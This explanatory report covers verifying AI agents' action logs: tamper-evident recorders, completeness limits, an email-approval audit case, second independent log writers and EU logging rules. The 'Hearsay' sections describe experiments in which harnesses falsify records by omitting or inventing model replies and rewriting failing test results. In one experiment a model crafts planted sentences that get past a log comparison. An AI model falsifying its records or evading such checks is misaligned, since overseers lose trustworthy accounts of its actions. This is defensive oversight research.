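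*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines all three techniques and tests them on a log of 10,000 artificial events, with records edited or deleted at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the last record both times. Adding Merkle trees, which fix the hashes of each batch of records when the batch closes, detected all of them. Only the outside checkpoint detected a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two valid histories and shows different ones to different people.

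This protection adds little delay or expense. The recorder added a median of about 48 microseconds per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the root of each batch on a blockchain, so that parties in a dispute do not need to agree in advance on who should hold the checkpoints. With 100 events per batch, they project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain. At one event per second, a batch takes 100 seconds to fill, so an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of records. Nobody can trust records written after the intruder takes control of the machine, either.

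### Events that the harness never recorded

If the harness never writes the revocation of change 99, the log shows the approval and then the deployment, whose record contains the approval's hash. Every hash and signature is valid and the checkpoint matches, because the harness computed them all from a log without the revocation. Numbering the records consecutively does not help, because a missing record leaves a gap only if the harness had assigned it a number.

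The recorders that developers built for agents in 2026 also cannot show that a log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" of their system. If an action bypasses the component that feeds the recorder, the recorder does not record it. Readers can detect a missing batch from the links between batches, but they cannot tell from the log whether somebody suppressed an event before its batch closed.

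*Right to History* describes PunkGo, a recorder for agents that run on a person's own computer. Zhang lists completeness as a guarantee, but it covers only actions that need permission from PunkGo's kernel, the trusted program at its centre. It also does not hold against anyone with full administrative access, who could stop the kernel, edit the stored log and rebuild the tree. The owner of a personal computer normally has that access. PunkGo can therefore give owners good evidence about their agents, but only much weaker evidence to outsiders about the owner.

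A log can pass integrity checks and still be incomplete, as a test of a third recorder shows. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs each agent run into a signed file with a trusted timestamp. In the evaluation, the system's checks rejected all three kinds of tampering. The system also recorded every expected language model call and every expected tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for tools. But across ten test scenarios, it captured on average only about 65 percent of the kinds of evidence each scenario called for, because it did not yet support the rest.

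NovaFabric also drops or summarises events when its local storage is full, so that recording never stalls the agent, though the loss shows up in a completeness score. A more serious problem is a dishonest holder of the signing key, who can sign a false file that no later check will detect. A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed the file, but not that its contents are true.

### Two histories with the same log

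*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this limit. It examines when an auditor can judge claims such as "every external email had a person's approval" to be supported, contradicted or undecidable. These verdicts correspond to "no violation", "violation" and "unknown".

In the paper's model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It may omit actions from its own records but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including all its records.

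The *same-records lemma* applies when a claim is true in one world and false in another, but the auditor has the same records in both. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both worlds, because either definite verdict would be wrong in one of them. The two runs of change 90 are an example.

In that example, the monitor had to answer by a deadline without evidence that the network had failed to deliver in time. Here the writer hides the evidence by never recording it, so neither a perfect network nor a longer wait would help.

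The *coverage corollary* follows. Suppose that, whatever happened, one more violating action could have occurred without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule can ever return "supported":

1. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong.
2. If the claim is true, consider another world with one additional violating action, which the audited party leaves out of its log.
3. The auditor has the same records in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second. By the lemma, the verdict must be "undecidable".

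Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints of the audited party's records do not change this result, because they are identical in both worlds. The paper proves a similar corollary that if only the audited party records human approvals, no sound rule can support the claim that a person approved every action.

Refuting the claim that an agent had permission for every email it sent is easier than confirming it. Suppose a gateway recorded that the agent sent an email, and a complete, independent log of permissions contains none for that email. These records establish a violation, whatever else the agent's log omits, and one violation is enough to refute the claim.

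The assumption that the audited party never invents actions may not hold for software built around a language model. For example, a harness could log an email as sent even though the mail server rejected it. The auditor then could not prove even an exception from the agent's log alone, and would need the gateway's record of the delivery.

### An email claim checked against three logs

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the argument with an invented company whose agent summarises legal documents and emails them. The company states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor cannot test that claim because it does not specify a period, any records or what counts as approval.

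The paper rewrites it as a claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a *grant*, a permission issued by the company's authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent. One grant may cover several documents, so a person can approve them together.

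Three parties write the evidence. The agent keeps its own signed log, the authorisation server logs grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server's log shows that a person approved it four seconds before delivery. The recipient and attachment match in all three logs. | Complied |
| tx-23 | The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the email to a press address. The server's log is complete and has no matching grant. | Violation |
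| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant. The company lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. | Undecidable |
| An extra email | The gateway has four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has three. No grant matches the fourth. | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 contradicts the claim about the whole month, no matter how many other emails complied. The confirmation in the chat window does not satisfy the rule, which requires a grant from the server. The logs also cannot show what the person who clicked the confirmation understood or intended.

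The auditor cannot report a violation for tx-31, because the missing grant may have been in the lost log. The loss is still worth reporting as a failure of record-keeping.

The fourth email shows the limits of both signatures and second records. The agent's log passes every signature check although it may lack an entry. The gateway's log shows the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its harness did not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log could show the cause if it also recorded which program sent each email.

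Even without tx-23, the claim would be unsupported until the auditor matched every March delivery to a grant. The gateway's log can be evidence of coverage only if it is complete and every external email must pass through the gateway.

### What readers can tell from one record

The email case is constructed, so it does not show how reliable real logs are. To measure this, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only an append-only log written by the harness itself. A language model made these judgements, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The study's human checks did not cover this question.

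Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the coding tool aider's own record and made aider falsify that record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it exposed none of the falsehoods. Comparing the record with a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites both results.

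Logs can also have gaps when no one interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the unmodified harness saved records that were missing tool calls. These records looked complete and orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had a second log.

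A careful reader of the log might notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested this by having five harnesses run fourteen tasks twice each. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark of software repairs. Three language models read the resulting records and identified the fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with at most 17 percent when they saw only the final code.

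The readers did much worse at telling whether a record was true. The researchers removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 records, and checked that the changes were not obvious. Readers received one record at a time, either an original or an altered copy:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
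| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also suspected two in five unaltered records. The models found omissions especially hard to notice. Asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and for 5 of 13 unaltered ones. DeepSeek suspected unaltered records more often than incomplete ones.

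The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages that supported their answers and say whether each was corroborated, and they overstated the corroborated share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A team that asks a language model to audit a log should therefore not treat the model's confidence as a sign that the log is accurate.

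### Comparing the harness's record with a second one

For the second record, Dai and colleagues placed a logging program at two points that a harness cannot avoid. At one point it logs all traffic between the harness and the language model, and at the other it logs the programs that the harness starts and the files that change. A simple program then compares this outside log with the harness's record. An item found only in the outside log is an omission, and an item found only in the harness's record is an invention or an alteration.

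The strictest test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5, a model from a third company. The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it also detected SWE-agent's genuine gaps.

An earlier test, which covered all five harnesses, produced more false alarms. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from a final tool output that the harness never sends back to the model. After the researchers extended the list of exceptions, one false alarm remained. A team that adopts this method will probably need some time to learn which differences are normal for its harness.

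The success came from a mechanical comparison. When the language models also received the outside log, they identified the fault about as often as they did without it. The researchers did not test whether the outside log helped the models find alterations.

### How a second writer can fail

A second log writer is also software, and it records only the data that reaches it. The experiments show several ways to evade it. In 14 runs, the researchers made a harness rewrite failing test results before they reached the model or the log. The half of the outside log that records model traffic therefore contained the false results. The other half recorded that the test program had ended with an error, which exposed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to hide. If the harness had altered some other detail of the output, the error code would not have exposed the change.

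Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to plant sentences in the record that would pass. None of the 65 attempts with new sentences passed, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record did. A small fix that lets each logged item account for only one item in the record stopped every attempt in the next round.

An agent can bypass the second writer if it has another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every network route out except the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded. A company's mail gateway or deployment service needs similar enforcement. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it runs. An auditor could then check that nobody had modified the gateway, although the hardware's keys would become a new point of failure.

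The same people may also control both writers. In *Hearsay*, whoever ran the test environment owned the outside log and could have rewritten it. To check the log, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. However, a provider's copies cover only model calls, and some providers might not keep or share them.

Alternatively, the service that the agent calls can write the second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello, in which each service signs a receipt for the call it received and publishes the receipt in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt. For the deployment team, the production server would sign a receipt for every deployment.

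Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipt when it acts without calling a participating service, that a service can collude with the operator, and that the public log can withhold receipts. If the log returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten pass every check and the owner has no sign of the others. Owners can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log or using several independent logs. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

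Given these weaknesses, a second record does not by itself prove completeness, but it does make an undetected omission less likely, since both records must lack the event. If a harness and a production server each miss 1 percent of deployments for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same deployment about once in 10,000. That estimate is far too low if one cause can affect both records, such as an agent with a route to production that neither records. When a team chooses a second writer, its independence from the first therefore matters more than a low error rate.

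Privacy is a real cost too. A second log of an agent's emails or prompts is another copy of confidential material, often in another organisation's hands. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how auditors may collect and keep evidence, and there are ways to reduce the exposure:

- Sello's receipts contain hashes of a call's input and output instead of the content, and only the agent's owner can decrypt them. Outsiders can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same agent's access token.
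- Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event under its own key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the others.
- *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* advises that the second record keep only the fields that the rule needs, with limits on access and storage time.

In the email case, the gateway would need to log the recipient, the time, the sending program and the attachment's hash, but not the text of the email. If the team also left out the recipient, nobody could match deliveries to grants, and the claim would be undecidable. A team can decide which fields to leave out only after it has settled which claims it wants to support.

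### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation.

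The duty does not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment in 2026 postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics;
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

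Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants may fall within the rules, while one that deploys website changes may not. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 12 does not specify who must write the log or which records would settle a particular claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not require cryptographic protection either. A provider could therefore have its own harness write the log, keep it for six months, and still be unable to show an outsider that the log is complete.

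ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, may fill in some of the detail. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs, for use with a risk management system. National bodies voted on an earlier draft between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. It was still at that stage in September.

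A related European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this work to Article 12. Once the EU adopts such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Neither draft was final by the end of September 2026, so providers cannot yet rely on them.

A separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, covers the identity and permissions of AI agents. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that these include the action the agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields could meet the requirement and still fail an audit, because an auditor could see that the agent sent an email but not whether the approval covered that recipient. The paper recommends that future guidance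 add the arguments and require a named second writer for every type of consequential action, with routine comparison of the two records.
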